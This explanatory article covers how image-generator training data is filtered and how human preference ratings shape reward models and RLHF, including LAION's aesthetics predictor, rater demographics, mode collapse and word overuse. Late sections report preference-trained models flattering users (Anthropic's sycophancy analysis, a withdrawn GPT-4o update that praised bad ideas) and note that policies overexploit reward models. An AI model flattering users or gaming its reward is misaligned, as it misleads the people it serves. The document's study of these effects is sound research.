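The filter is meant to find accurate captions, but it favors pictures that their owners are trying to sell. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any kind of website, 20 percentage points above the next. They sell pictures through search, so they have good reason to describe them literally. Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace for worksheets and lesson plans, also ranked near the top.

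### Machine-written captions

Most developers of recent image generators now have a model describe each picture rather than relying on alt text alone. LAION had early evidence that this could work. In preliminary tests reported by Beaumont, a program generated at least 40 captions per picture and used CLIP to pick the best. Evaluators rated the chosen captions 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.9 for human captions from MS-COCO, though somewhat under 10 percent of the chosen captions had obvious mistakes that a person wouldn't make.

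Developers still filter images by how well they match their captions. For its 2025 model Qwen-Image, Alibaba first discarded broken, small and oddly shaped files, then filtered by CLIP-type scores and predicted visual appeal, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes filtering thresholds that rise as training moves from small to large pictures, with human experts setting the standards for the final stage. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a model whose developers kept about 1.3 billion of roughly 10 billion pairs, a proportion similar to LAION's.

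Standards for the pictures themselves have become much stricter. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) gives a minimum of about a million pixels and 0.15 bytes per pixel, so each file must be at least 157 kilobytes, about 30 times LAION's minimum. Only about 3 percent of LAION-5B's English pairs have pictures more than 1,024 pixels in both width and height. Two further models score each picture for beauty and technical quality, and the picture must meet a cut-off for each.

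CLIP is poorly suited to checking the new captions. *MONET* (2026), a paper on an open image dataset, reports that CLIP cuts off most detailed descriptions because it can process only 77 tokens, and that its scores for long captions agree poorly with human judgment. LLaDA-Image's developers used a much larger model, Qwen3.6, to compare each caption with its picture, and dropped those that described objects, relations or text that weren't there.

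Earlier filters tried to exclude text in images, but developers now want it because users expect image generators to draw legible signs and posters. Mage-Flow's developers instructed their captioning model to write out any visible text and added artificial images of text in many fonts and languages to the training data.

A captioning model can describe beach umbrellas in detail but may not recognize Siesta Key, which the notebook seller's alt text named. *Symbiotic-MoE* (2026), whose data pipeline is modeled on that of Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, addresses this problem by giving the captioning model extra information about each picture. The developers note that ordinary models often fail to recognize specific people, places and things, or invent text that isn't in the picture.

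Outsiders can check few of these choices because most developers don't release their image-caption pairs. Stability AI named LAION's datasets as the source for early versions of Stable Diffusion. For version 3.5, released in 2024, it mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data", as Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*.

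## The raters behind the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

A CLIP score measures only how well a caption fits its picture, so a blurred photo of a parking lot passes the filter if its caption is "parking lot". To pick out attractive pictures for LAION-Aesthetics, LAION used another small model, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which estimates how much people would like an image on a scale of 1 to 10. It learned from the ratings of about 300 AI enthusiasts and of amateur photographers on a contest website. The photographers didn't know about the model.

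### A weighted sum of 768 numbers

Like the simple model that scored the bread answer, the predictor is a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers. It uses the 768 numbers *eᵢ* in CLIP's embedding of a picture, with weights *wᵢ* and a constant *b*:

*score* = *b* + Σ *wᵢeᵢ*

The published code has five layers, but they only multiply and add, so together they are equivalent to a single weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights to bring each predicted score close to the picture's average rating.

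The programmer RiversHaveWings (2021) had already fitted such a sum to ratings of photographs and used it to steer an image generator towards more attractive pictures. A weakness of this method is that each feature adds the same amount to the score, whatever else is in the picture. If the weights add points for mountain landscapes, a dull landscape gets the same bonus as a good one, and a beautifully lit teapot gets none.

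Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, the dataset's announcement, gives the sizes of the subsets that LAION made from its 2.37 billion pictures with English captions:

| Minimum score | Pictures | Share of all English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Raising the minimum score from 5 to 6 removes 98 percent of the pictures that scored at least 5. Because so many scores are close together, a kind of picture that scores half a point lower on average can nearly disappear from the stricter subsets.

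### Three sets of ratings

LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, trained the predictor on three sets of rated pictures. Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) has photographs from the contest website dpchallenge.com. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) has AI-generated images, and LAION-Logos has logos from LAION-5B. Taylor and colleagues traced where the pictures and ratings came from:

| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
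|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Average ratings per picture | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Raters | Members of dpchallenge.com | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 LAION volunteers |
| Total ratings (pictures × average) | 53.7 million | 176,000 | 40,000 |

SAC and LAION-Logos supply 0.4 percent of the ratings but 40 percent of the pictures used to train the predictor. Training uses each picture's average score, no matter how many people rated it, so a rating in SAC has about 175 times the influence of a rating in AVA.

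Many pictures had only one rating, so there was nothing to average. At least 80 percent of SAC's pictures must have had only one, because otherwise the average number of ratings per picture would be above 1.2. By the same reasoning, at least 52 percent of the logos had only one. One person's rating therefore set the score for at least about 30 percent of all the training pictures.

The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4 percent of SAC's ratings, or about 3,000 each. They and the 18 logo raters, at most 68 people in all, supplied about 90 percent of the ratings for 40 percent of the pictures.

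Having so few votes per picture leaves more random error in each score. If a single vote typically differs by 1.4 points from what a large crowd would give, the average of 210 votes is off by only 1.4 / √210, or about 0.1 points. But the predictor's weights are fitted to more than 400,000 pictures, so random errors in single votes mostly cancel out. The predictor still learns any taste that the same few dozen people share, because averaging over many pictures doesn't remove it.

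SAC's documentation warns that the raters were mostly Western and that their feedback would "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". They used a bot on the chat service Discord that generated images from their prompts and collected their votes. The bot's developer, JD-P, writes in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot* that the ratings were meant for training models to make generated images more pleasing. He also warns that the program that enlarged the images often ruined them, so some low votes may have been about the enlargement and not the style or subject.

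*Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* reports that the raters agreed to put their prompts, images and ratings in the public domain. Some of the images came from an early Stable Diffusion model, and the predictor trained on them was then used to select training data for Stable Diffusion's first public version.

LAION-Logos is much harder to trace. The announcement gives its size as 15,000 pictures, but Schuhmann's page for the dataset, *aesthetic-logo-ratings*, lists 26,700, which matches Taylor and colleagues' count. They found the dataset only after searching LAION's Discord server, where Schuhmann had posted an unlisted video about it.

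### What a contest vote measures

AVA looks like the most reliable of the three sets, but its scores measure something different because they come from themed contests. On dpchallenge.com, members submit photographs for a challenge, such as "Skyscape", and rate one another's entries from 1 to 10. The three photographs with the highest averages win ribbons. Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) collected the entries to 1,447 challenges for *AVA*, with between 78 and 549 votes for each photograph.

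A vote therefore partly depends on the theme and the other entries. Among the challenges with the lowest average scores were "Despair" (4.79), "Fear" (4.80), "Bored" (4.81) and "Pain" (4.82), while two of the five highest-scoring challenges were open only to previous winners. The predictor is trained to give the same score, 5.3, to a photograph that was half a point better than the typical entry for "Despair" and to one that was half a point worse than the typical entry in a contest with an average of 5.8.

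The theme can also affect whether a picture is used. If the predictor reproduced the contest scores exactly, the average entry for "Despair" would fall below 5, the minimum that LAION reports for Stable Diffusion's training data. AVA records each photograph's challenge, so a developer could easily have corrected for this by subtracting the challenge's average from each score before training the predictor.

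Averaging also hides disagreement. One photograph in the "Faceless" challenge averaged 5.46, close to the middle of the scale, but its votes were unusually spread out, with a variance of 5.27. Many voters found it funny, and others may have found it rude. Murray and colleagues noticed that photographs with widely spread votes tended to be unconventional. They published the full distribution of votes for each photograph, but the predictor uses only the average.

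Details that have little to do with the photograph itself can also affect ratings. In *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*, Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin (2014) examined an older collection from another website, photo.net. Owners had added decorative frames to more than 30 percent of the pictures, and framed pictures tended to score higher. A model trained on that collection could learn to give pictures higher scores for having frames.

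Buschek and Thorp looked up the 50 most active reviewers on dpchallenge.com, who had written more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95 percent were in the United States, Canada or Europe, and most seemed to be middle-aged hobbyists from small American cities. They did this more than a decade after Murray and colleagues collected AVA, so some of these reviewers may have contributed little to it.

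### Choosing the model by eye

Schuhmann tried several designs, and some more complex networks predicted the ratings slightly better. He chose the simple sum because, "in our subjective view", it gave the most appealing results when it ranked pictures from LAION-5B. According to Taylor and colleagues, he explains in the video that he also relied on his "subjective taste" to decide how much to use each dataset, and chose to include each one once.

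Checking the results by eye was reasonable, because a model's error on contest photographs and generated images doesn't show how well it ranks product photos and holiday snapshots from the web. But a panel of people could have compared the rankings without knowing which model made them, and there is no record of such a test. Schuhmann encouraged others to try better designs and larger datasets, and asked for volunteers to rebuild part of the process because he could no longer find his code. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a newer predictor.

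### Scores for museum art

Taylor and colleagues also had the finished predictor score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 reached 6.5. These were 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolors, 15 photographs and four other works. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two Japanese artists best known for landscapes, made 55 of them. None of the 177 came from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian collections.

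With so few images above 6.5, a small department could have none by chance. The counts at 6, where 3,284 images passed, are more informative:

| Department | Images | Median score | Share scoring at least 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% |
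| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0.02% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% |

At the museum's overall rate of 1.3 percent, about 80 images from the department for Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania would have scored 6 or higher, but none did. European sculpture and decorative art did almost as badly, and its median score is nearly the same. The predictor gives low scores to photographs of objects, which Taylor and colleagues acknowledge as a partial explanation. To separate the effect of an object's region from that of its form, they would have had to compare the same kinds of work across regions, such as paintings with paintings.

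In 15 of the museum's 19 departments, the median score was below 5. A filter with a minimum score of 5, like the one used for Stable Diffusion, would therefore have removed more than half of the images in each of those departments.

The researchers repeated the test with 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art. This comparison avoids much of the problem with objects, and the predictor's scores strongly favored realism. It gave scores of at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, both painters of French city scenes. Those two artists made 0.5 percent of the collection but about 16 percent of its top-scoring works. Only one of 762 works by Picasso reached 6.5, and none of the 479 by Dalí did. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

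Photographs make up about 60 percent of the predictor's training pictures, which may explain the preference. Taylor and colleagues suggest that its score measures photorealism more than beauty. That explanation fits Cortès's paintings better than Hokusai's prints, which are flat and stylized, so a picture's subject probably affects its score too.

### Captions that mention people

For LAION-Aesthetics itself, the researchers examined captions. They compared the 625,000 pictures that scored at least 6.5 with the full set of 1.2 billion, and measured how strongly a word was linked to a high score with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

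*PMI* = log( *P*(word and high score) / (*P*(word) × *P*(high score)) )

The bottom of the fraction is how often the two would occur together by chance. Suppose a dataset has a million captioned pictures, of which 1,000 have high scores and 5,000 have the word "lighthouse" in their captions. By chance, five high-scoring pictures would have that word in their captions. If 20 do, the PMI is log(20/5), or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. A PMI of 0 means no link, and a negative value means the word appears with high-scoring pictures less often than it would by chance.

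"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of the identity words tested and appeared in 15,706 high-scoring captions. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were less common than expected. "Gay" appeared in 102 of the captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were more common than expected, while those for Jews and Muslims were less common.

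PMI doesn't show how common a word is. "White" and "Latino" both had a PMI of −0.95, which with natural logarithms means they appeared about 39 percent as often as chance would predict. But "white" appeared in 9,617 high-scoring captions, while "Latino" and its variants appeared in 26.

Searching captions for words also can't show who is in a picture. "White" may refer to a dress or a wall, and the caption of a woman's portrait may give only the photographer's name. High-scoring pictures came more often from sites where artists and photographers sell or share their work, such as DeviantArt and SmugMug. Captions on those sites may differ from captions on shopping sites even when the pictures show the same thing.

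Krea, a company that develops image generators, found the predictor "highly biased towards depicting women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures, and bright images" (quoted in *the rise of opinionated models*, 2025). Krea still considers such scorers useful for removing bad pictures, but not for picking the best ones.

Taylor and colleagues interpret their results as an "algorithmic gaze," which they call imperial because it favors Western art, realist because it favors lifelike scenes, and male because it favors pictures with captions about women. In their view, the predictor reflects the taste of one white Western man, LAION's founder.

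The evidence for realism is the strongest. The Japanese prints don't obviously fit the imperial reading, but Taylor and colleagues explain them by a long Western fascination with Asian art. That is possible, but if high and low scores for non-Western art both count as signs of an imperial gaze, the scores can't test the idea. It is also uncertain how much Schuhmann's own taste affected the scores. He chose the datasets and the design, but thousands of photographers and a few hundred AI enthusiasts gave the ratings, and nobody has shown how different the scores would be with another design.

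### Where developers used the predictor

The predictor's best-documented use is in the first version of Stable Diffusion. Schuhmann writes that LAION gave the dataset to the team led by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, which trained the model on the images that scored at least 5. Taylor and colleagues write that the developers of PixArt-Σ, a 2024 image generator, also used the predictor, to select pictures from a company's internal collection.

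There is weaker evidence that Midjourney fine-tuned its model on the same subset of 600 million pictures. Buschek and Thorp write that it did, but they give no source. They also call this subset the smallest, though the smallest has 625,000 pictures.

Researchers also use the predictor to judge generated images. One group measured an attack on image generators by the share of the generators' output that scored above 6.5. A generator can do well on such a test by making more sunlit landscapes, even if its pictures don't match the prompts any better.

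### From scores to comparisons

LAION tried to collect more ratings from volunteers on the AI Horde, a network of people who share their computers to generate images. One of the network's apps supplied 175,060 ratings in about two weeks, almost as many as SAC contains, according to *The AI Horde Aesthetic and Artifacts Rating now on HuggingFace*.

Most newer datasets ask people to compare images instead of scoring them one at a time. Goree, Khoo and Crandall, in *Correct for Whom?*, explain that raters have no common idea of how an 8 differs from a 6, while a second picture gives them something to judge against. Three collections from 2023 became widely used, each with a reward model trained on it:

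- Pick-a-Pic has choices by users of a free web app, who picked the better of two images made from their own prompts. Its reward model is PickScore.
- Human Preference Score (HPS) began with choices that users of a Discord channel had made among generated images. Version 3 followed in 2025.
- ImageReward used paid raters from a professional company, most of them with university degrees, according to Caldas Vianna, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*.

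These models also take the prompt into account, which the LAION predictor doesn't. But most raters still come from fairly narrow groups. Caldas Vianna calls for ratings from people in the Global South and from people who don't use image generators, or even computers.

Averaging would still be a problem with a broader group of raters. Goree and colleagues had 165 adults in the United States compare pairs of photographs from AADB, an older dataset that gives each picture an average score. The scores predicted 58 percent of one participant's choices but 29 percent of another's, and for 12 participants they did worse than random guessing. The participants chose the picture they enjoyed more, while the original raters had judged "aesthetic" quality, so the difference in questions may explain part of the mismatch. Neither demographics nor the style and content of the pictures generally explained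 who would disagree with the average.

### When a user wants an ugly picture

Averaged preferences can also conflict with a user's instructions. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 ordinary image captions. A language model rewrote each caption to ask for something people usually dislike, such as blur, darkness or a gloomy mood. Image generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. The researchers gave several scoring models the rewritten caption and checked whether they scored the picture that matched it higher. A large language model provided the correct answers, which agreed well with those of human judges.

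| Scoring model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP, no preference training | 96.5% |
| CLIP, no preference training | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPS version 2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPS version 3 | 38.1% |

CLIP and BLIP, which score only how well text and picture match, did best. PickScore and HPS version 2.1 are based on CLIP, and ImageReward is based on BLIP, so their preference training seems to have made them worse at this task. Some declined much more than others, and PickScore did as well as GPT-5, which the researchers included for comparison.

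Training an image generator with such a reward model can give the generator the same problem. ByteDance trained a version of Flux partly on HPS version 2.1 scores. When Guo and colleagues asked this version for an unconventional picture, the result matched the request no better than the ordinary picture about 64 percent of the time.

The reward model HPS version 3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while pictures by Google's generator Nano Banana averaged 12.1. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because developers trained HPS mainly on photographs and generated images. Guo and colleagues reply that people also ask image generators for paintings, and that a generator trained to raise this score would learn to avoid such styles.

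Some developers now aim for a particular taste instead of an average one. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents a model, made with Krea, as "opinionated" and free of the oversaturated "AI look". In Guo and colleagues' test, it followed unconventional prompts better than the other versions of Flux, but that may be because it started from a rawer version of Flux. The reward model VisionReward takes another approach and scores qualities such as lighting, color and detail separately. Its developers still combine the scores into one number, but a user could in principle change how much each quality counts.

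### Language models as image raters

Developers increasingly use large language models that can process images as raters. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) compared several of these models with more than 40 human raters, all AI researchers. The raters compared pairs of generated images on overall quality and on six specific points, including anatomy, style and whether the requested objects were there.

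The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is how often two raters agree and *pₑ* is how often they would agree by chance. On overall quality, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.18 with the human raters, PickScore 0.16, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.14 and ImageReward 0.13. If chance produced 30 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.18 would mean about 43 percent agreement in total.

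These values are low, although Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that the models align well with people. When college students judged some of the same pairs, their kappa with the AI researchers was between 0.34 and 0.70, depending on the question. The correlations look better, at 0.50 for PickScore and 0.46 for GPT-4o, because near misses on the five-point scale count as partial agreement.

The language models also seemed to weigh the specific points differently from people. People's overall ratings had little to do with whether the requested objects were present, while Claude's were closely connected to it. The models also had trouble recognizing distorted human bodies, which people found easy. All of the models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

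## Human preference ratings in language models

For much of post-training, developers need to know which of two answers to a question such as "Why won't my bread rise?" is better. They ask human raters to choose, train a reward model on the choices, and use that model to judge far more answers. Unlike the raters behind the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, these raters usually compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

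### From a choice to a score

When a rater picks one of two answers, the choice gives only their order. A reward model turns many such choices into scores. Its input is a prompt with an answer, and its output is a single number *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts the scores of answers A and B into the probability that a rater prefers A:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

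If a reward model scores an answer that explains how to test yeast in warm water at 1.5, and one that only recommends buying fresh yeast at 0.5, it predicts a 1 / (1 + *e*^−1) = 73 percent chance that the rater will choose the first. The model's error is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the rater chooses that answer and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the rater chooses the other. The training program changes the parameters more when the error is larger. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73 percent.

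*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine answers at a time because one ranking gives many pairwise comparisons (36 for nine answers). The reward model was a six-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a new last layer that produced a score instead of next-token probabilities.

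Developers can use the finished reward model to train a language model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a program makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The program tries to maximize

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × log( *π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*) )

Here *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *π*₀ is the same probability before this training began. The second term penalizes moving away from the earlier model, because a model trained only to raise its score tends to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI set *β* to 0.02. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model.

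A reward model can also choose training data. A developer might generate 16 answers to each prompt and use the highest-scoring one as an example answer for the next model. The raters' preferences then influence the new dataset, even though it contains no ratings. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an open-source tool, CuratorKIT, for this kind of selection, with language models as judges. To check for toxic text, a small classifier accepts samples that score below 0.1, rejects those above 0.5 and can pass the rest to a language model. The tool also saves every rejected sample with the reason, so developers can see what their judges remove.

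### The raters behind InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and Upwork, a website for freelancers. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI compared the flags and rankings with its own researchers' and looked for roughly 75 percent agreement, so it tended to hire people who already shared the researchers' judgment. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually screen raters for agreement with one another and with experts.

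Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90 percent had a university degree. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American, at 17 percent.

InstructGPT's raters followed guidelines that called for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. When these aims conflicted, they put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In borderline cases, they were to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. The researchers also told raters to reward answers that admitted the limits of what can be known, and they suspect that this led the model to hedge too much. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that "there is no way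 to accurately predict" the result.

Two raters agreed on 72.6 percent of comparisons. If every comparison had a majority view and each rater departed from it independently, a rater would take the majority view 84 percent of the time. Most comparisons had only one rater, so roughly one label in six would contradict what most of the team thought. Agreement was lower in OpenAI's earlier work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with Scale AI's raters 38 percent of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46 percent of the time on summaries, where guessing would give 25 percent.

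The reward model's training set had 33,000 prompts, or about 800 per contractor. OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could answer questions in a shared chat room. The contractors' preferences weren't especially unusual, though. Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4 percent of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6 percent of choices by the group left out. A second set of raters, hired without the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did.

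The prompts also limited whose preferences the model reflected. Most came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people" rather than to human values in general.

### Who rates now

Juzek and Ward (2025) say in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* that the large companies conceal the details of their rating work and often recruit raters in the Global South. The companies also hire specialists for technical subjects. Hall reports that OpenAI paid 93 experienced Python developers to review programming tasks.

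Users also supply preference ratings. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called LMArena, anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked around thirtieth. A high rank can therefore reflect a style that voters like as much as the model's ability.

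Models now do much of the rating. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, uses ratings from GPT-4 instead of people. Some developers skip rating altogether. For the Olmo 3 reasoning model, the Allen Institute paired answers from a large Qwen3 model with answers from a very small one and labeled the large model's answers as preferred, assuming they would usually be better.

### How rankings change with the raters

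PRISM is the most detailed public record of which people prefer which model answers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded their backgrounds along with their ratings. Each participant held about six conversations, some on a subject of their choice, some about their values and some about a controversy in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

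The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and on the subject. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did much better on controversies than in ordinary conversation. Differences remained even when people with different backgrounds asked the same thing, such as "Does God exist?" When Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to Chatbot Arena's votes, OpenAI's models did significantly better than in PRISM, possibly because Arena's users ask more about programming.

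The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and measured how the whole American or British sample had rated that model. Smaller groups more often picked a model that others liked less. Groups of 100 men tended to leave everyone else worse off. Compared with representative groups, groups of 100 white participants in the American sample picked models that suited the population as a whole slightly better but suited non-white participants worse.

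No single model would have been most people's favorite. The most popular model in the American sample had a 45 percent chance of being a participant's favorite among the four on the screen, compared with 25 percent if participants had picked at random.

Other evidence suggests that raters' backgrounds matter less. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters judged how someone should act in everyday situations, with ten raters per situation. Similar shares of each demographic group favored actions that showed a given trait. Both results can be right, because PRISM deliberately focused on controversial topics. PRISM's participants also all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, which probably makes the differences look smaller than they are worldwide.

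The opinions that a reward model's scores favor depend on its training data. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared several reward models on the PRISM dataset and found statistically significant differences in whose views their scores matched.

### How averaging removes a minority's taste

The Bradley-Terry formula can give the same result for a divided group of raters as for an undecided one. Suppose 60 percent of raters firmly prefer brisk answers and 40 percent firmly prefer chatty ones. The reward model fits these choices best if the brisk answer scores log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher. It would learn the same difference from raters who hardly cared and each picked the brisk answer six times out of ten.

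Training then makes the majority's preference more dominant. If a model was equally likely to write either answer before training and *β* is 0.1, the RLHF formula reaches its maximum when the brisk answer is (0.6 / 0.4)^10, or about 58, times as likely as the chatty one. A 60–40 split among the raters becomes a 98–2 split in the model's answers. At OpenAI's *β* of 0.02, the chatty answer would practically disappear, although developers normally stop training well before that point.

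### A taste for the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that raters also tend to share a preference for typical text, meaning text to which a purely pretrained model assigns a high probability. The paper used 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which humans rated correctness and helpfulness separately. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42 to 47 percent.

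In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. The researchers call this a bias, but equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical. Some of the effect could therefore be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

Even a weak preference of this kind can narrow what a model writes. If a typical answer earns an extra reward of *α* × log *π*₀, then among equally good answers the trained model's probabilities become proportional to

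*π*₀^*γ*, with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

Here is the effect on three imaginary coffee jokes, all equally funny:

| | Before training | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical joke | 60% | 78% | 89% |
| Second joke | 30% | 20% | 11% |
| Least typical joke | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |

Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for an extreme case of this narrowing. The measured values of *α*, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The derivation therefore shows the direction of the effect more than its size.

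Models may still be able to give the rarer answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, the models' creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which training on example answers preserved variety and DPO reduced it, which suggests that the preference stage is responsible. But it also cites a case in which researchers traced one open model's habit of writing about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data, so the examples themselves seem to have caused that repetition. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models are more varied than the human text they should resemble, so the loss of variety isn't inevitable.

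### "Nuanced" and other favorite words

Juzek and Ward looked for the same effect in single words. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one only pretrained and one also post-trained, and had each write the rest. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained model's text and 51.4 times in the post-trained model's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of 814 words that the post-trained model used significantly more often, 813 were also more frequent in its text than in the real abstracts.

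To test whether raters caused this, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90 percent from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. The participants compared 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the favored words and the other with few. After excluding careless participants, the researchers kept 4,039 ratings. Raters chose the version with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time.

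The 52.4 percent preference is weaker evidence than it looks. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero instead of from 50 percent. Its standard error is about 1.6 points, which puts 52.4 percent one and a half standard errors from an even split, so chance could easily produce the difference.

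When the wordier version contained "nuanced", that version won only 46.6 percent of the time, which is also the opposite of the expected result. Juzek and Ward had seen a similar dislike of "delve" in an earlier experiment with 201 people from India, reported in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). Perhaps people have learned to associate these words with chatbots. Juzek and Ward also suggest that hurried raters take an impressive word as a sign of quality, but the experiment excluded the most hurried participants and so couldn't test this.

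### Length, layout and flattery

PRISM's designers told the models to answer in at most 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't decide the ratings, but each additional character still raised an answer's score. A numbered list or a closing question such as "Would you like to know more?" also raised it, while extra line breaks lowered it. Refusals lowered it the most, followed by phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." Together, these features explained only 6 percent of the variation in scores, so most of it came from the content of the answers, the participants' tastes and other differences.

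Preference ratings can reward flattery, because people may rate an answer highly for complimenting them rather than for the quality of its advice. In 2023 a team led by Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the company's preference data and found that agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

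### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Some ratings may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finding by the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier answer hardly predicted the later one. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered out of politeness. A rater who has to move a slider for a routine greeting may likewise have no preference.

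In other cases, raters form a preference on the spot, and wording the question differently would produce a different preference. Raters may also interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and each can apply their own meaning consistently. A developer who treats this as a clash of values would conclude that each group needs its own model, even though a clearer question would resolve the disagreement.

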